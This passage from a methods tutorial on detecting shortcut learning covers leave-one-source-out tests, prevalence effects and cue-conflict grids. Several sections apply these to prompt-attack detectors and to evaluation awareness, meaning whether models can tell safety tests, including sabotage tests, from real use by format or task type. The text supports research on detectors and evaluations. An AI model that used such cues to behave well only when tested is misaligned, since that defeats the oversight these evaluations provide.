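| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

This is close to the comparison in step four, although the two columns use different samples from each dataset. The deepset result is imprecise because its test set has only 116 prompts. The drops range from about 1 to 25 points, so the average is a poor guide to the drop on any one new source. Results also depend on the language model. When the InjecAgent dataset was withheld, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the dataset's malicious prompts, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

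### Problems with the pooled AUC

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one label, six all malicious and five all benign, so AUC can't be calculated for each of them separately. Fomin therefore pooled the predictions from all 17 rounds and calculated one AUC. Pooling has the problems described earlier for hospitals, and here it also compares scores from 17 different classifiers.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows how this can lower an AUC. Suppose a dataset has five positive and five negative items, and the features are useless, so each model predicts the share of positives in its training data. If the withheld item is positive, four of the other nine are positive and the model predicts 0.44. If the withheld item is negative, the model predicts 0.56. Every negative therefore scores higher than every positive, and the pooled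 AUC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from chance.

Real models show a weaker version of the effect. When Austin and colleagues withheld one item at a time from random data, logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5. They fixed this by also removing a random training item with the opposite label, which keeps the label balance the same in every round.

They studied single items and small random groups, but withholding a whole single-label dataset also shifts the balance of labels in the training data. The malicious share of Fomin's training data falls from 47% to 41% without Mosscap and rises to 52% without Dolly, a dataset of 10,000 benign prompts. Fomin trains the probes with equal total weight on each label, which should remove much of this effect.

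Even so, the scores from different rounds don't seem to be on the same scale. The best threshold was 0.01 for deepset and 0.73 for jayavibhav. A benign prompt from one round can therefore score above a malicious prompt from another, even if each classifier ranks its own dataset well. This mismatch may account for some of the 8.4-point gap, but the published results don't show how much.

Averaging the AUCs of the separate rounds would avoid the problem, but *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) points out that this fails when a round has no positives. In Fomin's study, only the six datasets with both labels could be averaged. These datasets had AUCs from 0.655 to 0.994 when withheld, but Fomin doesn't give the matching cross-validation AUCs.

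The paper reports a separate gap for mixed-label datasets. It averages 12.5 points across five datasets and ranges from 3.4 to 22.2. This is better evidence than the pooled AUC, because recognising one of these datasets doesn't reveal the label. It suggests the single-label datasets did not create the gap. The 12.5-point average excludes a sixth dataset, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it would raise the gap to 41.1 points. Fomin doesn't state whether these points are accuracy or AUC, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4.

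### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probes had learned. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 entries, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. Each entry is called a feature and ideally stands for a single concept, such as role play, which makes a probe's weights easier to interpret.

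A classifier given these features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. On the raw activations behind the 0.912 AUC, accuracy was 89.1%. The datasets are easy to tell apart, but as with Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department, that doesn't show that a model uses the difference. Part of the accuracy is also unavoidable, because even a perfect detector of malicious prompts would separate the malicious datasets from the benign ones.

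Fomin's test for individual features is called coefficient retention. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset i is withheld. Retention is the smallest ratio between the two:

r_j = min over i of [w_j(−i) / w_j]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 1.7 without dataset B and 0.3 without dataset C. The ratios are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.15, so r_j = 0.15, and most of the feature's weight depends on dataset C. A negative value means the feature switched from supporting one label to supporting the other.

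Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. This flagged 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 flagged features were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones overall, so comparing their activity between the two labels would not have identified them as shortcuts.

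Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because features that carry the same information can replace one another. For example, three features might all detect the same genuine sign of a malicious prompt and differ only in dataset C, where the first is more reliable. The full probe might give the first a weight of 1.8 and the others 0.1 each. Without dataset C, the three are interchangeable, so logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would give each about 0.67. The first feature's retention would be 0.67 / 1.8 = 0.37, low enough to count as a shortcut, although the probe still relies on the same sign. Taking the minimum also gives a feature a low score if just one of its 18 ratios is unusually low, however stable the others are.

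When Fomin removed all 14 flagged features, the average AUC on the mixed-label datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap, and retention is best used to choose features for closer inspection.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and deleting the flagged features. Their effects on the overall score on withheld datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better-tuned versions might do more.

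Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy the most. Deleting 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points on average. The overall loss combines large gains and losses, since accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one withheld dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Fomin infers that information about the dataset overlaps with information about whether a prompt is malicious.

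Some overlap is inevitable when most datasets have a single label. Any feature that separates a collection of office emails from a collection of attacks also separates benign text from malicious text, so this remedy would probably damage even an ideal detector. The result helps explain why the gap is hard to close, but it doesn't show that the probes used the wrong information.

### A different prevalence

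A withheld source often has a different share of positives from the training sources, and this can change a model's score even if the model is just as good on that source. Suppose a detector catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives in every source. Its F1 is 0.84 where 66% of items are positive, but only 0.36 where 7% are.

Those are roughly the rates of one facial movement, tightening the eyelids, in two of the datasets used in *Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network to detect action units, which are standard codes for movements of particular facial muscles. They trained it on four video datasets, tested it on a fifth, and repeated this with each dataset as the test set. For eyelid tightening, F1 was 0.852 on the dataset with the high rate and 0.224 on the one with the low rate.

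On average, F1 for this movement was 0.386 lower on a withheld dataset than on the training datasets, while AUC was only 0.027 lower. The network could still rank faces nearly as well, so most of the fall in F1 came from the movement's different prevalence in the withheld dataset and a threshold that no longer suited that prevalence. For the movement coded as action unit 14, AUC fell by 0.119, which is better evidence that the network became worse at distinguishing faces with the movement from those without it.

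Hinduja and colleagues also measured how much scores vary by chance. They repeatedly reassigned the people in a single dataset to different folds. The 95% margin for F1 averaged ±0.065 and was ±0.156 for the rarest movement. A drop smaller than the margin may be noise. Withholding whole datasets removes the randomness of assigning people to folds, as they argue, but the result still depends on which five datasets are available.

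Verma's audit of the Reuters news collection matched the prevalence directly. The best word-counting classifier's F1 was 0.9905 on the ordinary test and 0.8067 on articles with new subject headings. The new articles also had the lower share of fakes mentioned earlier, 11.9% instead of 46.1%. To restore the original share, the prior-matched analysis ("prior" is another word for prevalence) keeps all of the roughly 1,310 fake test articles and draws a random sample of real ones:

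real articles to keep = 1,310 × (1 − 0.461) / 0.461 ≈ 1,530

F1 averaged 0.9427 over 20 such samples. Matching recovered 13.6 of the 18.4 points lost. Verma attributes most of the drop to the changed prevalence and a badly placed threshold.

How much of the fall is due to prevalence, though, depends on whether the change in prevalence or the change in error rates is calculated first. The published results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of real articles on the ordinary test and about 5.5% on the new headings. If only the prevalence had changed, F1 would have fallen to about 0.97. Verma's test on newer articles supports this estimate, since F1 was 0.977 even though only 11.3% of those articles were fake. The low prevalence reduced F1 so much on the new headings because the false-alarm rate had risen too, so neither cause has a fixed share of the loss.

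An auditor should therefore report the error rates for each label alongside any F1 score, and preferably the AUC too. Here the AUC fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872. Average precision needs the same caution as F1 because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence, although Verma describes the metric as immune to prevalence. The high AUC doesn't show that the classifier could distinguish true articles from false ones, because all the real articles in the new test still came from Reuters.

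AUC can't show whether a fixed threshold will work on a new source. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of prompt-attack detectors that tests this separately. It sets one threshold at a low false-alarm rate and checks it on withheld datasets.

### Harder items and less training data

The withheld source may also be harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on new sources, illustrates this with a task of finding wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are harder to detect. A model might do badly on North American photographs for this reason, whether it was trained on photographs from Europe or from North America.

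The solution is to compare two models on the same test items, as in step four above. For the wheat images, a model trained partly on the test regions was 63.3% accurate, while one trained only on other regions was 49.6% accurate. Both were scored on the same regions, so harder photographs can't explain the 13.7-point difference. *WILDS* typically replaces some of the original training images instead of adding to them, so the amount of training data also stays about the same. The comparison still can't separate shortcuts from legitimate knowledge, because the model trained partly on the test regions can learn both from them.

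The size of a drop can depend greatly on the baseline. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a sarcasm detector on forum posts and reports that its F1 fell 14.6 points, from 0.788 on forum posts to 0.642 on tweets. But a model trained on tweets scored only 0.688 on tweets, so training on forum posts instead accounts for only about 4.6 points of the drop. The other 10 points arose because these tweets are a harder test or provide less training data.

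A changed mix of items is easier to check. If a model scores 100 on one type of question and 75 on another, moving from equal numbers to a 30:70 mix should lower its average from 87.5 to 82.5. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) made this calculation for new test sets modelled on SQuAD, grouping questions by the type of answer required. The changed mix explained little of the observed drop. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a more general method that divides a drop into parts due to three causes: a greater share of hard but familiar items, a changed relationship between features and labels, and items that were rare or absent in training. A failed shortcut could contribute to the second part, but so could a change in how annotators apply the labels.

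A researcher can check whether the loss of training data matters by removing the same number of items at random, as Lee and Benes did with trees. A learning curve, which plots the score against the amount of training data, is a rougher check. When Verma halved the training set from 27,177 articles to 13,588, a word-counting classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9814 to 0.9765. A modest loss of data would therefore have little effect on the score for that collection.

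Removing the only examples of a particular kind from the training data hurts a probe more than removing the same number at random. In Fomin's study, two datasets consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin withheld one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when both were withheld. Together the two datasets hold only 920 prompts, less than 1% of the total. The probe must have learned something from one dataset that helped it catch requests in the other, but this could have been what harmful requests look like or a writing style that the two datasets share.

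### Different definitions of the label

Two sources can use the same label for different things. The prompts labeled malicious in Fomin's datasets range from requests for dangerous information to attempts to extract a password. A probe trained on some of these definitions of malicious may classify prompts correctly by those definitions and still score lower on a dataset that uses a different one.

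*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) trained object detectors on one photograph dataset, tested them on another, and scored only the categories that both datasets label. Performance still fell sharply, so missing categories were not the only problem. This check is partial because two datasets can share the category "car" and still have different rules for when to label a distant or half-hidden car. A stricter check is to ask annotators to relabel a sample of the withheld source using the training sources' instructions. If the model's score rises substantially on the new labels, part of the drop came from the difference in labeling rules.

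### Testing in both directions

If there are only two sources, a researcher can train a model on each one and test it on the other. Haroon did this with two collections of Urdu news, using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. About half of the news in each collection is fake.

| Training collection | Accuracy on the same collection | Accuracy on the other collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ax-to-Grind | 92.9% | 50.1% |
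| Notri-Fact | 95.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles as fake. The difficulty of the articles is unlikely to explain this, because the model trained on Notri-Fact classified the Notri-Fact test articles very accurately. Haroon reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.005 for the failed transfer. This must be a mistake, since labelling every article as fake would score about 0.33. The figure is probably the F1 for real articles alone.

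Haroon attributes the result to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Notri-Fact articles, real or fake, average about 160 to 170 words, so a rule that treats long articles as fake would produce that result. A model trained on Notri-Fact could not learn this rule, which fits its better performance when tested on Ax-to-Grind.

The length control provides little support for this. Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and retrained the model, and F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model could evidently do well on Ax-to-Grind without the full difference in length, but it might still have used that difference when it was available. The cut also left some of the cue in place, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words.

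The averages also exaggerate the usual difference in length. Half of all Ax-to-Grind articles have at most 39 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a minority of very long articles must account for much of the high average for fakes. A rule based on length alone would misclassify many of the short fakes.

A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles and give them to the model trained on the full-length Ax-to-Grind articles. If length caused the failure, the model should then label many of them as real. Haroon did not apply the length limit to the transfer test, so length remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

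When a model gives nearly every item the same label, a researcher should also rule out a technical fault. Haroon found a similar collapse when training on WELFake, a mixed collection of English news, and testing on the Reuters collection that Verma audited. This is surprising because WELFake also includes Reuters articles, so even a publisher shortcut should have partly transferred. For one of the sarcasm tests, Haroon reports in one place that repeated runs collapsed and in another that a technical error stopped the run from finishing. It would take only minutes to check that both datasets code their labels the same way and to inspect a few predictions by hand.

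### Detectors that cannot be retrained

Someone choosing among finished detectors usually can't withhold a source from the detectors' training. The alternative is to find out what each detector was trained on and test it on something else. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 released prompt-attack detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks built from the outputs of tools that AI agents use. Liu set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items.

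A detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, one of the two agent benchmarks. Its published training data include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Across all the detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.01 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Even between the two agent benchmarks, tau was only 0.28.

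Liu also checked whether PIGuard did better on attacks whose wording it had seen in training. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into the second agent benchmark, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks with familiar wording and 55.8% of the others. The comparison is rough because only nine texts were unfamiliar, but it shows no sign that familiar wording helped. The format of the training examples seems to have mattered more, so a search for copied text can miss an important similarity between a detector's training data and a benchmark.

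## Separating the cue from the label by design

All the comparisons so far use previously collected items. In the Reuters news collection, every true article came from one agency, so no split of the data can show how a classifier would treat a false Reuters story. To find out, a researcher has to write one. Such experiments supply the combinations of cue and label that the original sources lack.

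### The two-by-two grid

Suppose a classifier has to tell computer code from ordinary prose, but all the code in its training data has Spanish names and comments, and all the prose is in English. Two features with two values each make four combinations, and the training data contain only two of them:

| | Spanish | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Training items, class X | Missing |
| Prose | Missing | Training items, class Y |

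A rule based on language fits the training items as well as a rule based on content. Language is the cue here because the classifier is meant to recognise code.

The missing cells are the cue-conflicting ones. To fill them, a researcher finds, writes or edits examples of English code and Spanish prose, then sees where the trained classifier puts them:

- A classifier that follows content puts English code in class X and Spanish prose in class Y.
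- A classifier that follows language does the opposite, so its accuracy on these items is close to zero.
- A classifier that needs both features before it answers X puts everything in class Y. So does one that has simply fallen back on a default answer.

A model that puts every item in one class scores 50% on the new items, the same as guessing, so an auditor should report accuracy for the two cells separately. A score far below 50% is more informative than one near 50%, because a model that can't solve the items would guess and get about half of them right, while a model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following some pattern. If the cells are equally hard, the gap in accuracy between consistent and conflicting items also estimates L, the model's reliance on the cue.

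Tasks with more than two possible outcomes make the distinction easier to see. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained robot-control models on pairs of tasks, in some cases filming each task from its own camera position. They then swapped the camera positions and counted how often the robot attempted the task associated with the view instead of the one it was instructed to do. A robot that reached for the right bowl but dropped it failed without taking the shortcut. Models trained on the same data differed widely in how often they followed the view, and the small model SmolVLA never did. The grid therefore has to be run on each model, because the training data alone don't determine which feature a model will use.

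### HANS and contrast sets

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an influential early example for language. In the inference dataset MultiNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is usually true if the premise is. HANS includes generated sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer". BERT was right on 84% of MultiNLI's own test items but on only 4% to 16% of these HANS pairs, depending on their type.

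HANS fills only one column of the grid, because every item has complete overlap and only the label varies. On its own, it could not distinguish a model that follows overlap from one that answers "implied" to everything. BERT's score on MultiNLI rules out the second possibility. Later researchers reused HANS items to test larger models. For example, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) draws three test sets of 3,000 items each from HANS.

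*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses a different method, which doesn't require identifying the cue first. Experts edited existing test items just enough to change the right answer. The edits keep most of the original wording and so most of its cues, including ones nobody has noticed. A surviving cue that pointed to the right label before the edit now points to the wrong one. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model's F1 fell from 79.9 out of 100 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones.

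### Which of two features a model learns

HANS targets a single family of suspected cues. In 2026, a researcher used AI agents to run the grid on pairs drawn from 37 features, to see which feature in each pair a model learns when its training data never separate them. The features ranged from language, capital letters and a planted word to hedging, lying and sycophancy (defined here as going along with a user's false claim). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form a complete grid. The researcher trained on each of these pairs in both directions, for example Spanish code against English prose and then Spanish prose against English code, for a total of 1,326 contests.

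Each contest had four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote passages for all four cells. Both values of a feature drew on the same pool of topics, so that the topic would not reveal the class. A script added simple marks such as capital letters.
2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked that each passage had the intended features.
3. A classifier learned to separate two opposite cells, which had the uninformative labels X and Y.
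4. The classifier then labelled passages from the other two cells, where the features disagree.

The researcher compared two main kinds of classifier. One was the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, with all its weights fine-tuned for the task. The other was a linear probe on that model's activations, averaged over the passage.

The result of a contest is a margin in log-odds. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the answer that feature A implies, the log-odds are log[p / (1 − p)], measured in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Averaging over the two crossed cells gives the margin by which A beats B. The researcher found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicts these margins fairly well:

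margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work the same way. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4 (invented numbers), language should win by 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the odds.

To test the formula, the researcher estimated the strengths from all pairs but one, then predicted which feature would win in the remaining pair. The prediction was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When feature A beat feature B and B beat feature C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

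Features that run through the whole text, such as language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data contrasted emotional passages full of falsehoods with flat, accurate ones. When the classifier was then given a flat passage that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic, it classed the passage with the flat, accurate ones at odds of about 270 to 1.

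This is a problem for detectors of lies or sycophancy built from convenient sources. If the honest and dishonest examples also differ in tone or layout, the detector will probably learn those differences. The problem was less severe when a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, was fine-tuned. All of its safety-related features became stronger, and the one for harmful advice strengthened the most.

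Filling in part of the grid often helps. When the researcher added one of the missing cells to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the last cell right in 69% of pairs. It failed systematically when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. A designer who can collect only one of the missing combinations should still collect it, but can't assume this solves the problem.

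Giving each feature a single strength also misses some effects. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the training data contrasted confident, happy passages with hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the data contrasted confident, sad passages with hedged, happy ones. When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in around 40% of the fine-tuning runs and gave the same answer to almost everything. An auditor who tests only one pairing, in a single run, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about two such features.

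The passages are synthetic, and the features in each training set match perfectly, which is rare outside single-label sources. The researcher put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The researcher worried mainly about the generated passages, which had only been spot-checked. Nobody had reviewed the code in detail either. The ranking for probes was almost the same on four other language models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it. This doesn't address the worry about the passages.

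### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used for real. It matters for safety because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only when tested. Researchers usually measure it by collecting transcripts from tests and from real use, then checking whether a model, or a probe on its activations, can separate them.

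The test transcripts typically come from benchmarks and the real ones from logs of user conversations, so every source has only one label. A classifier could separate them by recognising a multiple-choice layout, with no idea of what a test is. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a grid to check for this, with context (test or real use) as the label and format as the suspected cue:

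- The test prompts in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- The real prompts in casual format were the opening messages of users' conversations with ChatGPT.
- For real prompts in benchmark format, a language model rewrote those user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- For test prompts in casual format, Devbunova used the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

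She trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from only the first two groups, as in earlier work, with 1,076 prompts in each and matched lengths. The paired probe learned from all four. This is the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
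| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. When the language model rewrote user messages in formal, academic prose without changing their layout, the probe classified hardly any of them as tests, so tone doesn't explain the result. This control also shows that the probe wasn't just detecting machine-rewritten text.

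Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the difference in context, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each of the four groups has its own origin and a single label, and the probe's test items came from the same four groups as its training items, so it could have succeeded by learning what each group looks like. The perfect score on the MuTual prompts makes this explanation more likely, since the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it comes from a test. Devbunova calls that group an approximation. A better check would be to train on these four groups and test on casual test questions and formatted user requests from other sources.

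The results show that format controls the standard probe's answer, but some of its false alarms may still be reasonable. A user's request rewritten with four lettered options no longer looks like something a user would send, and a careful human might also call it a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models. On 500 ordinary chat transcripts, the best model separated tests from real use with an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's grid of 5,733 prompts, the best AUC was 0.622, and some models that had done fairly well fell to chance. Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B went from 0.676 to 0.508, and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.644 to 0.491.

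The grid contains single prompts instead of whole conversations, so some of this fall may be because the models had less text to judge from. The pattern of errors is better evidence that they relied on format. Those two models correctly labelled more than 90% of the test prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the real prompts in that format, so they were calling nearly everything in benchmark format a test. Their scores on the ordinary transcripts probably depended a good deal on format too.

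### Matching the transcripts at the source

Rewriting prompts is one way to separate context from format. Another is to collect test and real transcripts that already differ as little as possible. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked 12 models to classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from live use, and the score was the share of "test" answers. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

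The two groups still differ in their mix of material. Chats make up 315 of the 413 test transcripts but only 188 of the 333 real ones, and the rest are longer sessions in which a model uses tools. A predictor that used only whether a transcript was a chat would have an AUC of about (1 + 0.763 − 0.565) / 2 = 0.60, by the formula for a source-only baseline. The models did much better, but 0.60 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

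Li and colleagues examined a different cue, the model that wrote the transcript. Their pipeline generates new test transcripts with the model under study, while the real ones come from many models, so a recognisable writing style could reveal the label. To measure this, they had six models judge real transcripts written by each of the six, with about 50 per judge-writer pair. All of these transcripts had the same correct answer, so the writer's identity should not have affected the scores, but it explained 11.25% of their variation. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

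A popular remedy is to delete the last reply in a real conversation and have the model under study write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but the original writer still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation. They recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge, which removes most of the difference in style. When those aren't available, they put the scores from each family and type of conversation on a common scale and blend the result into the original scores at a weight of 10%. In six models this moved the AUC closer to the AUC from same-family transcripts, though such a small weight can correct only part of the bias.

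The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, matched the tasks themselves. It wanted to know whether its simulated coding environment would seem real to the models inside it. As Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the institute took logs of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a language model summarise each session as a task. It then ran those tasks in the simulation, where another language model plays the user and produces the outputs of the tools. The resulting data fill three of the four cells:

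| Task | Real environment | Simulated environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary staff work | Staff logs | The same tasks, run again |
| Research with an opportunity for sabotage | Missing | The institute's safety tests |

Souly and colleagues showed models a real and a simulated transcript of ordinary work and asked which was the test. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But when sabotage tests were paired with staff logs, the models tended to pick out the tests. Since the simulation had been fairly convincing on ordinary work, the models probably recognized the sabotage tests by the kind of task involved.

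A firmer conclusion would require filling the missing cell, which would mean giving a model real opportunities to sabotage real safety research. Without that cell, nobody can check whether a model would be just as suspicious of such a task in genuine use. If it would be, its suspicion during the test would not make the test less representative.

Two details complicate the result for ordinary work. The staff logs all come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge's simulated transcripts come from the judge itself, so for judges other than Sonnet 4.5, the writer's style differs between the two groups. Also, a judge that reliably scores below 50% can tell the groups apart but reverses the labels, so scores below chance do not prove that the simulation is indistinguishable from real use.

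### How edited items can mislead

Editing can add a new cue while removing an old one. When the language model in Devbunova's study turned user messages into multiple-choice questions, it sometimes filled in an answer. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten questions as tests with those answers present, and 94–95% after she removed them. The accidental cue hid part of the effect here, but in another study it could create an apparent effect. Passing the unedited items through the same tool, with instructions to leave the suspected cue unchanged, means that any traces the tool leaves will be spread across all four cells.

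A model can also learn a cue from the new items if they go into its training data. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with items like those in HANS but left some types out. The original BERT had correctly accepted every inference like the one from "the authors were supported by the tourists" to "the tourists supported the authors". The retrained model rejected all of them. Every added item with a passive premise had a false inference, so BERT had probably learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of one.

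Artificial items may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on HANS items where overlap gives the right answer (75%) and the wrong one (77%), so general difficulty doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors. Gardner's team made a similar check on four of their ten contrast sets by answering the items themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the models' scores did. DROP was not among the four, and some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps, so part of that 25.7-point decline may reflect harder questions.

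An edit meant to remove a cue can also change the correct answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the safeguards against this. One language model rewrites an item to remove the cue, a short program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks whether the meaning is unchanged. If either check fails, the first model tries again with feedback. The method counts a cue as used by the classifier only if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the label that the cue points to.

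Their system also addresses a limitation of most grids, which test only cues someone already suspects. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule that a computer can check. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier wrongly gives the cue's label more often on cue-conflicting items than on items without the pattern. Only patterns that pass go on to the editing stage.

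On MultiNLI, this process found the known cues of word overlap and negation, though neither was specified in advance. It confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data. The confirmed list may be slightly too long because, when an item contains several cues, the default procedure removes them together, so the effect of one cue could be attributed to another.

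Neither automation nor expert editing can certify that a model is free of shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power, because they can reveal a problem when a model fails but test only the edits that someone thought to make. UNMASK searches more widely, but only for cues that a language model can propose and a short rule can detect, so it would probably miss something as diffuse as an annotator's writing style.

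## When every source shares the shortcut

Comparing sources exposes a shortcut only if the cue is more reliable in some sources than in others. A shared shortcut, which works about equally well in every available source, can go undetected in both a breakdown of accuracy by source and a leave-one-source-out test.

In the earlier simple model of cue-following, a classifier follows the cue with probability L and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. Suppose the agreement rate q(s) is 90% in every source an auditor has. The last column shows what would happen in a new source where that rate is 20%.

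| Model | L | a | Accuracy in every available source | Accuracy in the new source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the cue | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it half the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80% | 45% |
| Always follows it | 1 | not needed | 90% | 20% |

The available sources can't separate the first two models, and they make the third look best. The formula for L gives zero divided by zero. Withholding a source doesn't help, because a model that learned the cue from the other sources can use it just as well on the withheld one. The drop is zero, and an auditor could easily take that as evidence of skill. Adding sources with the same shortcut would make the mistake more convincing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that training data can't show that a feature is unstable if its correlation with the label is the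 same in every source.

Comparing cue-consistent with cue-conflicting items inside one source would still separate the first two models, but only if someone has thought of the cue.

### How sources come to share a cue

Datasets with different names can come from the same procedure. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI in the same way, and the hypotheses gave away many labels in both. The same thing can happen when one language model writes the fake or incorrect items for several datasets, since the model's style then marks the same label in all of them.

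Copying has a similar effect. HaluBench, for example, contains items copied from HaluEval QA, along with their cues. An auditor can deal with this by treating the two as one source if the copying is documented or easy to detect.

Some cues appear in every source because they are part of what the data record. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after diagnosis. A detector that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who are the ones it needs to find. Other hospitals treat collapsed lungs in much the same way, so adding their images would probably add more examples of the same cue.

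### Outside datasets that miss known shortcuts

Researchers often test a question-answering model on datasets that it did not train on, and treat a high score as evidence that it has learned the task. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether such tests favour the models that rely least on shortcuts. They took ten models trained on SQuAD and ranked them by accuracy on each of five outside datasets. They then ranked the same models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, which favour answers that

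- share words with the question
- share rare words with the question
- appear close to the question's words in the passage
- have a particular length
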